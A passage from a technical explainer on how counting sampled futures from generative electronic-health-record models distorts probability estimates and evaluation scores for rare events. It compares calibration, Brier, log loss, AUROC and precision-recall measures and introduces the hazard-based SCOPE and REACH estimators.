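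The standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. It groups patients into bins by their estimates and averages the gap between each bin's average estimate and its event rate, weighting each bin by its number of patients. Lyu and colleagues use ten equal-width bins. Over 19 intensive-care tasks, their model's counted probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.030, against 0.012 for the best conventional model, which they had fitted to each task's outcomes. Sampling error probably contributes to the difference, but so does model error, since nobody had adjusted the generative model's probabilities to match observed outcomes.

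Bins of equal width can hide the problem with rare events. In the population of 100,000, the bin from 0% up to 10% contains everyone with no hits or one hit. Estimates of zero are too low and estimates of 5% are too high, but these errors largely cancel, leaving an average estimate of 0.068% in the bin against an event rate of 0.087%. The calibration error over all ten bins is only 0.0004. If every distinct estimate gets its own bin, the error is 0.0013, which is larger than the event rate in the whole population, 0.001.

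Waxler and colleagues instead use bins with equal numbers of patients to check CoMET's predictions of how often people will visit a doctor or hospital. This works well if the estimates are spread out, as they can be for common events such as office visits. In the example, 98.4% of people have an estimate of zero, so they would fill nine of ten equal bins. The tenth would hold everyone with a hit and more than 8,000 people without one. A plot with one point for each possible count would show the overestimates clearly, especially if it also showed how many people each point represents.

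### Why group averages stay accurate

As in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, totals and averages are much more accurate than individual estimates. This holds for any large group chosen without looking at the estimates, such as women over 70 or the patients of one clinic. Most people's estimates are slightly too low and a few are far too high, but the estimator is unbiased, so these errors largely cancel. In the population of 100,000, the estimates add up to 99.5 expected events on average, which is the true figure. Sampling gives this total a standard deviation of 2.2, while the actual number of events would vary by about 10 from one such population to another.

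The same cancellation helps generated records pass checks of whether they look realistic. Lyu and colleagues compared each patient's next 24 hours with a single generated day. Of 2,697 kinds of recorded event, only 16 occurred in a detectably different share of patients in the generated days. But with one future per patient, every individual estimate is either 0% or 100%. Waxler and colleagues generated 25 one-year futures for each of 20,000 patients and found that the rates of diagnoses, drugs, lab tests and procedures agreed strongly with the real ones. An event that affects one patient in a thousand would appear in about 500 of those 500,000 futures, but for any single patient with that risk, all 25 futures usually lack the event.

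Agreement of this kind is good evidence about the model, but it does not show that an individual patient's estimate is close to p, and it does not hold in groups selected by their estimates. If a clinic in the example called in the 75 people with three or more hits, their estimates would average about 16%, but only 5% of them would have the event.

### How the standard scores respond

The next table compares three ways of forecasting for the population of 100,000: using the model's exact probabilities, counting outcomes in 20 sampled futures, and giving everyone the average risk of 0.0995%. The scores are averages over many repetitions.

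| Score | Exact probabilities | Counting, K = 20 | Same risk for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.00097 | 0.00102 | 0.00099 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.0062 | infinite | 0.0079 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Average precision (higher is better) | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. To find what sampling adds to it, split the difference into p̂ − p, the sampling error, and p − y:

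E[(p̂ − y)²] = E[(p̂ − p)²] + 2E[(p̂ − p)(p − y)] + E[(p − y)²]

The middle term is zero because the estimate is right on average and the random draws are independent of the real patient's outcome. The last term is the Brier score of the exact p. The first term is the variance of the counting estimator, so counting adds only the mean of p(1 − p)/K to that score.

For a calibrated model, the Brier score of the exact p is the mean of p(1 − p). Counting therefore multiplies the score by 1 + 1/K, however rare the event is. With 20 futures, the score rises by 5%, even though the relative error is 10 for each of the 99,000 low-risk people in the example.

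Small differences in the Brier score can matter for a rare event because the useful range is narrow. Solo and colleagues report a score of 0.015 for deaths in hospital, using 100 counted futures per prediction. Death occurred in 1.85% of cases, so forecasting 1.85% for everyone would have scored about 0.018. By the formula, using 20 futures instead of 100 would add about 0.0006 to the model's score, or a fifth of the gap between its score and that of this uninformative forecast. All of these scores round to 0.02 at two decimal places.

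Sampling error can also change which model wins a close comparison. Lyu and colleagues' generative model had an average Brier score of 0.0892, slightly worse than the best conventional model's 0.0889. If the generative model's exact probabilities were roughly calibrated, estimating them from 50 sampled futures would have added about 0.0017 to its score. The exact probabilities would then have scored better than the conventional model.

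The Brier skill score makes the effect more visible by comparing a forecast's Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the event's average rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the first score to the second, so it is 0 for the constant forecast and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, it is +2.4% for the exact probabilities and −2.4% for counting. By this measure, giving every person the average risk is more accurate than counting futures, even though the model is perfect.

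### Correcting scores for a finite number of futures

Weather forecasters have studied this problem for longer than developers of health-record models. They run a forecast many times from slightly different starting points, call the set of runs an ensemble, and have "fair" scores that correct for the number of runs. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) explains that fair scores reward ensembles whose members behave as though they came from the same distribution as the observation. Uncorrected scores can reward overconfident forecasts.

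For the Brier score, a correction follows from the variance formula. The average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1) is exactly p(1 − p)/K, so subtracting it from each squared error removes the contribution of sampling:

corrected score = (p̂ − y)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1)

This needs at least two futures, drawn independently from one distribution. The 2026 weather paper gives the same condition of independent draws from one distribution for its own fair score. A health-record model meets that condition as long as the program doesn't selectively discard unfinished futures.

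The corrected score measures the quality of the model's p, while the ordinary score measures the quality of the numbers a user receives. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a generative weather model, uses the ordinary Brier score because its aim is to evaluate probabilities from an ensemble of a specific size. The ordinary score is the relevant measure for a hospital that will only ever sample 20 futures, but a developer deciding whether to improve the model or the sampling needs both scores.

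### Log loss and the impossible event

Log loss is −ln(p̂) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p̂) if it does not, averaged over patients. A single event that follows an estimate of zero makes the average infinite. In the example, about 67 of the 99.5 expected events follow an estimate of zero, so an infinite score is almost certain.

Software often avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny number, and the choice of that number can determine the result. With the same sampled futures from the example, a replacement of 10⁻¹⁵ gives a log loss of 0.025, about three times the constant forecast's 0.0079. Using 10⁻⁶ gives 0.011, and using 10⁻³ gives 0.0075, which is slightly better than the constant forecast.

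Log loss also has corrections for ensemble size, but they are for a different kind of forecast. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which calls log loss the Ignorance score, corrects it for forecasts that summarise an ensemble with a bell curve. In *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024), a corrected score from only six ensemble members identified the right correlation between two forecast quantities, while the ordinary score from six members did not. These methods work for quantities such as temperature, where every member contributes to the mean and the spread, but twenty futures without a death contain no such measurements of the risk of death.

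No exact correction is possible for a fixed number of yes-or-no futures, because the average of any quantity calculated from the number of hits is a polynomial in p, and −ln(p) is not. Sampling until the first hit makes an exact correction possible. If the first hit comes on future n, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is zero when n = 1, equals −ln(p) on average. An evaluator could use this sum to calculate log loss without bias, but each patient who had the event would need 1/p futures on average.

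### Ties and AUROC

AUROC uses only the order of the estimates, so estimates that are far too high don't lower it if they are in the right order. In the example, 66% of the pairs of one person with the event and one without it have equal estimates. These ties lower AUROC because each counts as only half a success, which is what a random guess would achieve on average.

Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, measured this loss by asking vision–language models, which take images and text as input, whether a photograph of a manufactured product showed a defect. The answer was yes or no, so they could read the exact probability of "yes" from the model and compare it with the share of "yes" among sampled answers. On the MVTec AD benchmark, the average AUROC over four models was 0.812 with 16 samples, 0.867 with 256 samples and 0.889 with the exact probabilities. The models,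 images and questions were the same throughout, so sampling accounts for the whole difference. Most images in this benchmark show defects, so a score can lose accuracy through sampling even when the event is common.

Song and Lee also looked at images for which "no" was the more likely answer. A program that records only the more likely answer gives all of these images the same score. Within this group, the exact probabilities still separated defective images from normal ones and unusual video frames from ordinary ones, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.89 depending on the model and the benchmark. Ties can therefore hide a lot of information.

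An evaluator must group tied cases together when calculating AUROC. Some programs process them one at a time, which makes the result depend on the order of the data. Song and Lee show that this can move AUROC up or down by half the share of tied pairs. In the example, the reported AUROC for counting could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.99, although the correct value is 0.66.

In *On the ROC area of ensemble forecasts for rare events*, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson (2021), of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, used a 50-member ensemble to predict whether more than 50 millimetres of rain would fall in a day, which happened in about 1% of cases. The curve behind AUROC plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold for a warning falls. With counts, the lowest informative threshold is one member out of 50. Below that, the only option is to warn everywhere,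 so a straight line fills in the rest of the curve. As a rule of thumb, half of the curve is missing when an event's frequency is 1/K. The measured AUROC fell for events with a frequency below 3%, but it did not fall with two methods that avoid the ties.

Adding random variation to each member's rainfall, by the same rule everywhere, made members cross the 50-millimetre limit more often and raised AUROC by 4.5% without improving the underlying forecasts. Forecasting one day ahead instead of five, a real improvement, raised it by 4.8%. Drawing two random variations per member, which gave 100 possible hits, increased the artificial gain to 7.9%.

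One of their remedies fits a smooth curve through the available points, assuming that the scores for events and non-events each follow a bell curve. This estimates what the forecast could achieve with unlimited resolution, but it was the least certain method for the rarest events, where the points lie close together. For the other remedy, Ben Bouallègue and Richardson broke ties among forecasts in which no member exceeded the limit by ranking those with more average rainfall higher. This raised AUROC almost to the level of the fitted curve. A hospital might similarly rank patients with no deaths in their futures by how many futures include intensive care, but this would help only if intensive care is a good guide to the risk of death.

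### Precision and recall

AUROC can be high even if most warnings are false, because the many patients without the event keep the false positive rate low. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the event. Average precision summarises how precision changes as the true positive rate, also called recall, rises, and it depends on how common the event is. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) gives an example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

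In the example, a clinic that knew the exact probabilities could flag the 1,000 high-risk people, with a precision of 5% and a recall of 50%. It would miss the other half of the events, which happen to low-risk people. With counting, flagging everyone who has at least one hit gives a precision of 2.0% and a recall of 33%. Requiring two hits raises precision to 4.9% but cuts recall to 13%. To find more than 33% of the events, the clinic would also have to flag people with no hits, chosen at random. Low recall is low sensitivity in the medical sense, and sampling causes only part of it here, the drop from 50% to 33%.

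Average precision falls by more than half in this example, but counting doesn't always look worse on precision-recall measures than on AUROC. Waxler and colleagues used CoMET to sample 60 futures per patient and predict the first diagnosis of six diseases. CoMET beat the best conventional model on only one disease by AUROC, but on all six by the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers suggest that the AUROC results may reflect too few futures for such rare events.

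*Resolving power* (2023) explains that the precision-recall curve gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Patients there have several hits, and counting can separate them from the rest fairly well. AUROC also depends on the order of the great majority of patients lower down, many of whom tie at zero. CoMET's results are consistent with a model that identifies high-risk patients well but cannot rank the others with 60 futures, though other explanations are possible.

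Ties can also inflate a precision-recall score. Average precision uses only precisions that some threshold achieves. Another common method joins the points on the curve with straight lines, which include values that no threshold can reach. In the example, this method nearly doubles the score for counting, from 1.1% to 2.0%. Song and Lee found a larger distortion when they used a model's yes-or-no answers to detect violence in videos. No threshold had a precision above 52%, and the average precision was 51%, but the straight-line area was 74%. The model's exact probabilities scored about 70% by both methods, so the straight-line method scored the yes-or-no answers higher than the probabilities they came from.

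## What more futures improve and what they cannot

The ties and the noise in counted estimates both shrink as K grows, so the obvious remedy is to sample more futures. How much this helps depends on how good the model is. For one patient, write π for the true probability of the event and p, as before, for the probability under the model. The error of a counted estimate then has two parts:

p̂ − π = (p̂ − p) + (p − π)

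The first bracket is the sampling error, which averages zero over many batches. The second is the model error, which is the same in every batch. Squaring both sides and averaging over batches gives

E[(p̂ − π)²] = p(1 − p)/K + (p − π)²

and only the first term contains K. Take the patient from the start whose true risk is 6% and whose p is 3%. The typical error, meaning the square root of this sum, is 4.9 percentage points with 20 futures, 3.5 with 100 and 3.0 with 1,000. It can never fall below 3.

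The two terms are equal when K = p(1 − p)/(p − π)², which is about 32 futures for this patient. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the model. If p is wrong by a fraction δ of its own size, the break-even number becomes

K = (1 − p)/(δ²p)

This is also the number of futures that gives a relative error of δ. For a model that is off by half of p, it is 36 at p = 10%, 396 at 1% and about 4,000 at 0.1%. Extra futures therefore soon stop helping much when events are common and the model is mediocre. With rare events, sampling error can remain the larger problem for thousands of futures, unless the model is badly wrong. If p is 0.1% and the true risk is 1%, model error exceeds sampling error after about 12 futures.

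### Where published scores level off

Nobody can observe π, so researchers usually increase K until an accuracy score stops rising. For common events, the score stops rising after only a few futures. In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, which followed roughly one in five discharges in their training data. As they added futures, the changes in AUROC fell below 1% after 3 futures, and those in the area under the precision-recall curve did so after 10. They took this as support for using 20.

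A small change from one step to the next can be misleading, though. Suppose a score's shortfall from its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/K, as the sampling variance does, so that it equals c/K for some constant c. Going from K − 1 to K futures then adds

c/(K − 1) − c/K = c/(K(K − 1))

while c/K is still missing, which is K − 1 times as much. If the tenth future improved a score by 1%, another 9% could remain.

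Waxler and colleagues varied the number of futures for the largest CoMET model on three groups of tasks: listing what will happen during an emergency visit, predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and predicting the first diagnosis of six diseases. Scores in all three groups rose steadily, then levelled off to varying degrees from about 64 futures. The number of futures mattered most for predicting first diagnoses, each of which fewer than 1.5% of patients receive within two years. The researchers suggest this may be because most patients have a low probability of these events.

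In the main comparison on those six diseases, CoMET used 60 futures, slightly fewer than the number at which scores began to level off. The sweep therefore supports the researchers' suggestion that using too few futures lowered CoMET's AUROC there, but this explanation may be incomplete. For high cholesterol, CoMET used 80 futures and the outcomes were more common, yet its AUROC was still lower than that of the conventional models on every diagnosis task. Waxler and colleagues say that the cause is unclear. One advantage of the conventional models is that they could learn from up to 5 million labelled histories per task, while CoMET was not trained on any specific task.

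The definitions of the six diseases may also have reduced CoMET's accuracy. A real patient counted as having a chronic disease after two outpatient visits with the diagnosis, or one emergency visit or hospital stay. In a generated future, one matching code was enough. A single outpatient code can record a suspicion that a doctor later drops, so even a perfect model would overestimate the risk under these rules, and generating more futures would not correct the error.

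### More futures or a larger model

Lyu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with TWICE, their model of intensive-care records. They trained it on data from 127,332 patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. One day after a patient enters intensive care, TWICE samples 50 futures and uses them to predict the answers to 19 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's blood pressure will fall too low or whether they will need a ventilator. Most of the questions are about the next 24 hours.

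For comparison, the researchers trained 144 configurations of conventional models directly on the outcomes and picked the best. On new patients, TWICE had an average AUROC of 0.836 and the best conventional model 0.834, a difference well within the margin of error. TWICE had a clearly higher area under the precision-recall curve, 0.523 compared with 0.495. So TWICE, like CoMET, does better against conventional models on the measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

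To find out what the futures contribute, Lyu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same data and tested each with two amounts of sampling. The scores are average AUROCs over the 19 tasks.

| Model size | 20 futures of at most 4,096 tokens | 50 futures of at most 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7 million parameters | 0.771 | 0.803 |
| 26.2 million parameters | 0.784 | 0.818 |
| 79.3 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.822 (with 40 futures) |

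Sampling more and longer futures took four to five times as much computation and improved every model's score by about 0.03. Making the model 6.8 times as large improved the score by 0.023 when the amount of sampling was small. The smallest model with more and longer futures therefore beat the largest with fewer and shorter ones, 0.803 to 0.794. It probably took no more computation either, because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to model size. These scores come from the validation patients, whom the researchers also used to choose their settings, so the scores may be slightly too high.

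In the table, the number and the length of the futures change together. When Lyu and colleagues kept the limit at 4,096 tokens, going from 20 to 40 futures raised the largest model's AUROC by 0.022, and going from 40 to 50 raised it by only 0.003. They conclude that the improvement had nearly leveled off by 50 futures.

However, the first step adds 20 futures and the second adds only 10. Suppose that AUROC with K futures falls short of its value with unlimited futures by c/K. The gain from 20 to 40 futures is then c/40. That gain was 0.022, so c is 0.88. The gain from 40 to 50 should then be c/200, or 0.0044, which is close to the measured 0.003. But the shortfall at 50 futures would still be c/50, or about 0.018. Fitting c to the smaller gain instead gives a shortfall of 0.012. Both estimates are more than half the gain from 20 to 40 futures. AUROC need not follow this rule exactly, and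 the 0.003 is uncertain, but a small gain from ten more futures is weak evidence that 50 are almost as good as an unlimited number.

### A scaling law for the number of futures

With a formula for the gain from more sampling, a developer could predict the benefit before generating the extra futures. Lyu and colleagues credit McCann and colleagues, in *Continuous value tokenization improves medical event foundation models* (2026), with deriving such a scaling law and explaining why estimates improve as the number of futures grows.

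For the Brier score, a law of this kind follows from the earlier result that counting adds the mean of p(1 − p)/K:

Brier(K) = Brier(∞) + m/K

where m is the average of p(1 − p) over all patients. Each doubling of K halves what sampling adds to the score. If TWICE is roughly calibrated, m is about 0.087. Sampling then adds 0.0044 to the Brier score with 20 futures, 0.0017 with 50 and 0.0009 with 100. Going from 20 futures to 50 removes more of the error than going from 50 to infinity.

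A developer can also use the law to estimate the limit without sampling anything new. Score the forecasts from the whole batch of K futures, then score them again using only half of the batch. On average,

2 × Brier(K) − Brier(K/2) = Brier(∞)

because the terms in m cancel. If this limit is well below the current score, more futures will help. If it is close to the current score, a better Brier score requires a better model.

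AUROC has no equally simple law, because the loss depends on how much the patients' risks vary.

### What a plateau shows

An unweighted average across tasks can hide an event for which counting still barely works. The next table shows the AUROC of a perfect model for three invented events. The common event has a 40% risk for half of the patients and a 5% risk for the others. The concentrated rare event is the one from the population of 100,000, with a 5% risk for 1% of people and a 0.05% risk for everyone else. The diffuse rare event has a 0.1% risk for half of the patients and a 0.01% risk for the other half. The last row shows the average over 19 tasks, of which 17 are like the common event and two are the rare events.

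| Event | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rare, concentrated | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rare, diffuse | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Average of 19 tasks | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.743 | 0.748 |

Doubling the number of futures from 50 to 100 raises the average AUROC across the 19 tasks by about 0.001, and many developers would stop there. At that point the AUROC for the diffuse event is still 0.52, little better than guessing, and it takes about 10,000 futures to reach 0.70. This improvement is hard to see in the average because a rise of 0.1 in the AUROC for one event raises the average by only about 0.005.

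The two rare events level off at very different points, although one is only about twice as common as the other. For the concentrated event, half of the cases come from patients with a 5% risk, and 100 futures contain about five hits for each of these patients. For the diffuse event, even the higher-risk patients have only about a 10% chance of a hit in 100 futures. The number of futures needed therefore depends on the model's p for the patients the forecast should pick out, and the event's overall rate is a poor guide to it.

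The TWICE experiment could not have detected a problem with very rare events. Lyu and colleagues accepted a task only if at least 50 of the 8,947 stays in their validation data had the event, a rate of about 0.6% when every stay is eligible. The plateau they found applies to events at least that common. The CoMET sweep is more informative because Waxler and colleagues plotted each task separately, and the rarest outcomes were the ones that kept improving with more futures.

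Even when the AUROC for a single event has reached its limit, the individual estimates may still be poor. With 100 futures, the estimates for the concentrated event have almost the same AUROC as the exact probabilities, but 95% of the low-risk people have no hits and get an estimate of zero. The remaining 5% get an estimate of at least 1%, which is twenty times their risk or more. The relative error for the low-risk group is about 4.5, and it keeps falling in proportion to 1/√K long after the AUROC has levelled off. A hospital that only wants to call in its highest-risk patients can stop adding futures once the AUROC levels off, but a hospital that compares each person's risk with a threshold of 0.1% needs more.

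### Errors that remain with unlimited futures

Comparing two models with the same number of futures can show how much of the error depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues used 20 futures per patient both before and after giving an ETHOS model extra training by reinforcement learning. The training used patients whose outcomes were already known and rewarded the model for each generated future with the right outcome. This reduced the calibration error for 30-day readmission from 0.082 to 0.033. Since the number of futures did not change, sampling error can't have been the main source of the original 0.082.

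One error is visible in the generated futures themselves. The original model generated 122 tokens per year, while real records contained 244. The extra training raised this to 234 with one method and 209 with another. A model that generates half the real number of tokens per year probably also underestimates the risk of many events within a fixed window. Generating more futures would reduce the random variation in its estimates but leave them centered on the wrong values.

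Sampling more futures would also close only part of the calibration gap between TWICE and the best conventional model, because the conventional model would still benefit from learning directly from each outcome.

Training records are also a finite sample, so rare events are hard to estimate from them for the same statistical reason as from sampled futures. If an event occurs m times in the training data, even a perfect summary of those data gives its overall rate with a relative error of about 1/√m. An event that affects one patient in 10,000 would occur about 13 times among TWICE's 127,332 training patients, and the relative error would be about 28%. Among CoMET's 106 million training patients, it would occur about 10,600 times, and the relative error would be about 1%.

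Forecasting an event for a particular patient requires more than its overall rate. If only 1% of patients have a history similar to that patient's, and the event is no more common among them, the expected number of relevant cases is 0.13 in TWICE's training data and 106 in CoMET's. A model can partly make up for a shortage of relevant cases by learning from related diseases and less similar patients, but generating a million futures adds no information about how often the event actually happens.

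Some rare events cannot appear in any sampled future. Waxler and colleagues gave tokens only to the 1,500 most common medical procedures, which account for 97.3% of those recorded, so CoMET cannot generate any others. Lyu and colleagues merged most codes found in fewer than 0.5% of training patients into a broader category or a token that means only "other". TWICE may generate the broader category, but counting cannot recover the specific event from it.

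Next-token loss, the usual measure of training progress, can also miss problems with rare events. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each real next token, and most tokens record routine measurements and drugs. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* reports an experiment that changed how much patients with very long records contributed to training. The version with the lowest loss had an average AUROC of 0.834 over four tasks, while a version with a slightly higher loss had 0.861. All of these predictions used 20 futures.

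In the same study, changing how stretches of records were chosen for training raised the AUROC for death in hospital, which occurred in 1.95% of admissions, from 0.836 to 0.868. This gain of 0.032 needed no extra sampling and was larger than the 0.022 that Lyu and colleagues measured when they doubled the number of futures from 20 to 40. But each method was trained only once, and on a later release of the same hospital's data, the same change lowered the score slightly, from 0.855 to 0.851. Differences between training runs, or between batches of 20 futures, may explain part of both results.

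TWICE underestimates the probability of some rare events. Lyu and colleagues looked at the drug orders that follow an abnormal reading, such as high potassium or low blood sugar, and compared those in the generated futures with those doctors actually placed. Four of six kinds of order appeared at only 0.4 to 0.5 times their real rate. TWICE still ranked patients by their chance of getting each order about as well as a conventional model did. Sampling more futures could refine that ranking, but the estimated probabilities for those four kinds of order would remain about half as large as they should be.

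The error did not affect orders for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, which appeared at the correct rate. TWICE's generated days also matched the real ones closely in the earlier comparison, but such a comparison has little power to detect errors in the rates of rare events. Even in 9,000 stays, an event with a rate of one in 1,000 occurs about nine times, so a model rate half as large could easily go unnoticed because of chance variation.

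CoMET's generated rates can be further from the real ones than their strong overall agreement suggests. Waxler and colleagues compared the logarithms of the two rates, which gives rare codes as much weight as common ones. For the largest model, the rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.9 for diagnoses and 1.6 for drugs. Part of this difference is chance, because the real rates came from 20,000 patients and many codes are rare. The figures also don't show whether the generated rates were too high or too low. They suggest that the rates of individual rare events can be unreliable, but are weaker evidence that the model underestimates all of them.

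### Sampling settings that remove rare events

Developers can also introduce error through how they draw tokens. Text generators often use settings that avoid unlikely tokens. A temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and discards the rest.

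These settings can be harmful even if the event is not especially rare. Suppose a year of care takes 600 tokens, and at every step the model gives 60% to one routine token, 39.99% to another and 0.01% to death. The probability of death within the year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁰⁰ = 5.8%

At a temperature of 0.8, the probability of death at each step falls from 0.01% to about 0.0012%, and the risk for the year falls to 0.7%. With top-p at 95%, the program keeps only the two routine tokens, so death never occurs and a million futures would give an estimate of zero. The rule of three would then put the risk below three in a million, but this bound would apply to the altered sampling process, not to the model's own risk of 5.8%.

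The damage is so large because death is fairly likely over a year but very unlikely at any single step. The same is true of most medical events that can happen at any time. CoMET, TWICE and the models in the study of training sequences all sampled at a temperature of 1, and Lyu and colleagues report drawing from the full distribution. Developers who reuse text-generation software for models like these should check both settings before counting sampled futures.

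### Futures that stop before the answer

Some futures reach the token limit before the simulated patient dies or goes home, so they don't show whether the patient dies in hospital. Lyu and colleagues call these futures undecided and leave them out of the count.

Doubling the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens reduced the share of futures that stopped at the limit from 40.6% to 28.5%. This made little difference for the 17 tasks that look ahead two days or less, for which at least 91% of futures gave an answer at either limit. For death in hospital, the share of decided futures rose from 58% to 70%, and the number of stays without a single decided future fell from 116 to 3.

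The longer limit raised the AUROC by 0.032 for death in hospital and by 0.035 for death in intensive care, compared with an average of 0.006 for the other 17 tasks. More usable futures can explain only part of this. For death in hospital, the average number of usable futures rose by a fifth, from about 29 to 35. A larger proportional increase, from 40 to 50 futures, had added only 0.003 to the average score. Most of the improvement probably came from a less distorted selection of futures.

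A short calculation gives the size of the distortion. Let d₁ be the chance that a future ending in death finishes within the limit, and d₀ the chance that a future ending in discharge does. As K grows, the share of deaths among the decided futures approaches

p × d₁ / (p × d₁ + (1 − p) × d₀)

This equals p only if d₁ = d₀. Suppose p is 10%, deaths tend to come early so that d₁ is 90%, and d₀ is 68%. About 70% of futures are decided, as in TWICE, but the estimate approaches 12.8%. If deaths usually follow a long illness, so that d₁ is 50%, and d₀ is 72%, about 70% of futures are still decided, but the estimate approaches 7.2%. For a rare event, the formula simplifies to about p × d₁/d₀, so if futures with the event are half as likely to be decided in time as futures without it, the estimate will approach about half the model's probability.

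Lyu and colleagues found evidence of such a distortion. Futures finish early when patients die or leave soon. In one of their models, which used a shorter stretch of each patient's history, doubling the limit lowered the average predicted risk of death from 1.08 times the rate in the training data to 1.00 times. In TWICE itself, the average stayed at 1.12 times that rate. An unchanged average doesn't rule out errors for individuals, since estimates can be too high for patients who would die early and too low for those who would die late.

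Generating replacements, as Pang and colleagues do, reduces the sampling error but leaves the selection unchanged, because the replacements have to pass the same test. For the first diagnoses, Waxler and colleagues retried up to twice when CoMET's futures did not reach the end of the two years. If a retry means starting again from the patient's real history, retrying favours futures with few events per year, which are more likely to be those of healthy patients.

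Treating an undecided future as one without the event is no safer, because it makes the estimate too low whenever some of the unfinished futures would have ended in death. Xiao and colleagues normally ignored undecided futures during reinforcement learning. When they treated these futures as wrong answers instead, the AUROC for readmission fell to 0.720, below the model's 0.739 before any extra training. They attribute this to the model learning from incomplete evidence.

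A hospital can at least report the range of estimates that the unfinished futures allow. Suppose 35 of 50 futures finish and 4 of these end in death. Discarding the other 15 gives an estimate of 11.4%. The share of all 50 ending in death would be 8% if none of the 15 would have ended that way, and 38% if all of them would have. Sampling 5,000 futures with the same limit would leave this range about as wide, because roughly 30% would still be unfinished.

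The range narrows only if the program lets the unfinished futures continue. It can resume each one from its last token, so the futures that have already ended need no more computation. Lyu and colleagues recommend a limit long enough to determine the answer in nearly every future, so questions about a whole hospital stay need a longer limit than questions about the next day. A longer limit means more computation per future, and counting already needs a great many futures for rare events. Solo and colleagues' methods need far fewer tokens than counting because they use the probabilities that the model calculates at every step. The reduction is largest for rare outcomes.

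## Reading the model's step-by-step probabilities instead of counting

At each step of a sampled future, the model gives the event's hazard, which is the probability that the event comes next given that it has not yet happened. Sampling uses the hazard to draw the next step, but counting records only whether the event occurred. If the hazard of death stays near 1 in a million throughout one future and climbs to 1 in 50 during another, both futures will usually count as zero.

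*Efficient Variance-reduced Estimation from Generative EHR Models* (Solo et al., 2026) presents two new estimators computed from saved hazards, which are the model's probabilities of the outcome at each step. SCOPE (Sum of Conditional Outcome Probability Estimates) adds the hazards up. REACH (Risk Estimation from Anticipated Conditional Hazards) combines them the way actuaries combine yearly death rates into a chance of survival.

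### Two ways to use the hazards

SCOPE leaves the sampling unchanged. The program generates an ordinary future and adds the hazards until the event occurs or the time window closes:

S = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ

Here hₜ is the hazard at step t, and m is the step at which the event occurs, or the last step of the window if it never does.

REACH changes the sampling. At each step, the program notes the hazard, sets the event's probability to zero, rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. The event never occurs, so the future always runs to the end of the window, at step n. A patient on this path would get through every step without the event with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), so the risk along the path is

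R = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

With K futures, each method reports the average of its K results.

Suppose a future has three steps, with hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the event does not occur. Counting gives 0, SCOPE gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08, and REACH gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.0783. If the event had occurred at the third step, counting would have given 1, and SCOPE would still have given 0.08.

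SCOPE's figure is higher than REACH's because it adds the later hazards in full, without reducing them for the chance that the patient has already had the event. Futures where the event comes early offset this, because the sum stops at the event. The table shows how the two effects balance in a simplified model where only the event's occurrence is random and the other tokens are fixed.

| What happens | Probability | Counting | SCOPE |
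|---|---|---|---|
| Event at step 1 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Event at step 2 | 0.0198 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Event at step 3 | 0.0485 | 1 | 0.08 |
| No event | 0.9217 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Average result | | 0.0783 | 0.0783 |

The estimate from one counted future has a standard deviation of 27 percentage points here, compared with about 1 point for one SCOPE future. REACH gives 0.0783 every time, with zero error, because the event is the only random thing in this model and REACH does not sample it.

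The same happens over a longer future if the hazard is steady. In the earlier example of a year with 600 tokens and a 0.01% chance of death at each, the risk for the year is 5.8%. A single REACH future gives exactly this. The estimate from a single SCOPE future has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and counting would need about 800 futures to be as precise.

SCOPE adds almost no computation to generating futures, because the program only has to save one more number, the hazard, at each step. If the program didn't save the hazards, a transformer, the type of network behind ETHOS, can recompute them by processing each finished future in one pass, which is much faster than generating the future again.

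### Why both are right on average

For SCOPE, let Dₜ be 1 if the event first occurs at step t and 0 otherwise. At most one Dₜ can be 1, so the result of a counted future is Y = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ. If a future is still running and has had no event before step t, Dₜ averages hₜ over the possible next draws. SCOPE replaces Dₜ with hₜ at every such step. By the law of total expectation, replacing a random quantity with its average, given everything before it, leaves the overall average unchanged, so E[S] = E[Y] = p.

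For REACH, take any complete future x that does not contain the event, and let P(x) be its probability under ordinary sampling. Removing the event at step t leaves a total probability of 1 − hₜ for the other tokens, so rescaling divides each of their probabilities by 1 − hₜ. The probability that REACH generates x is therefore

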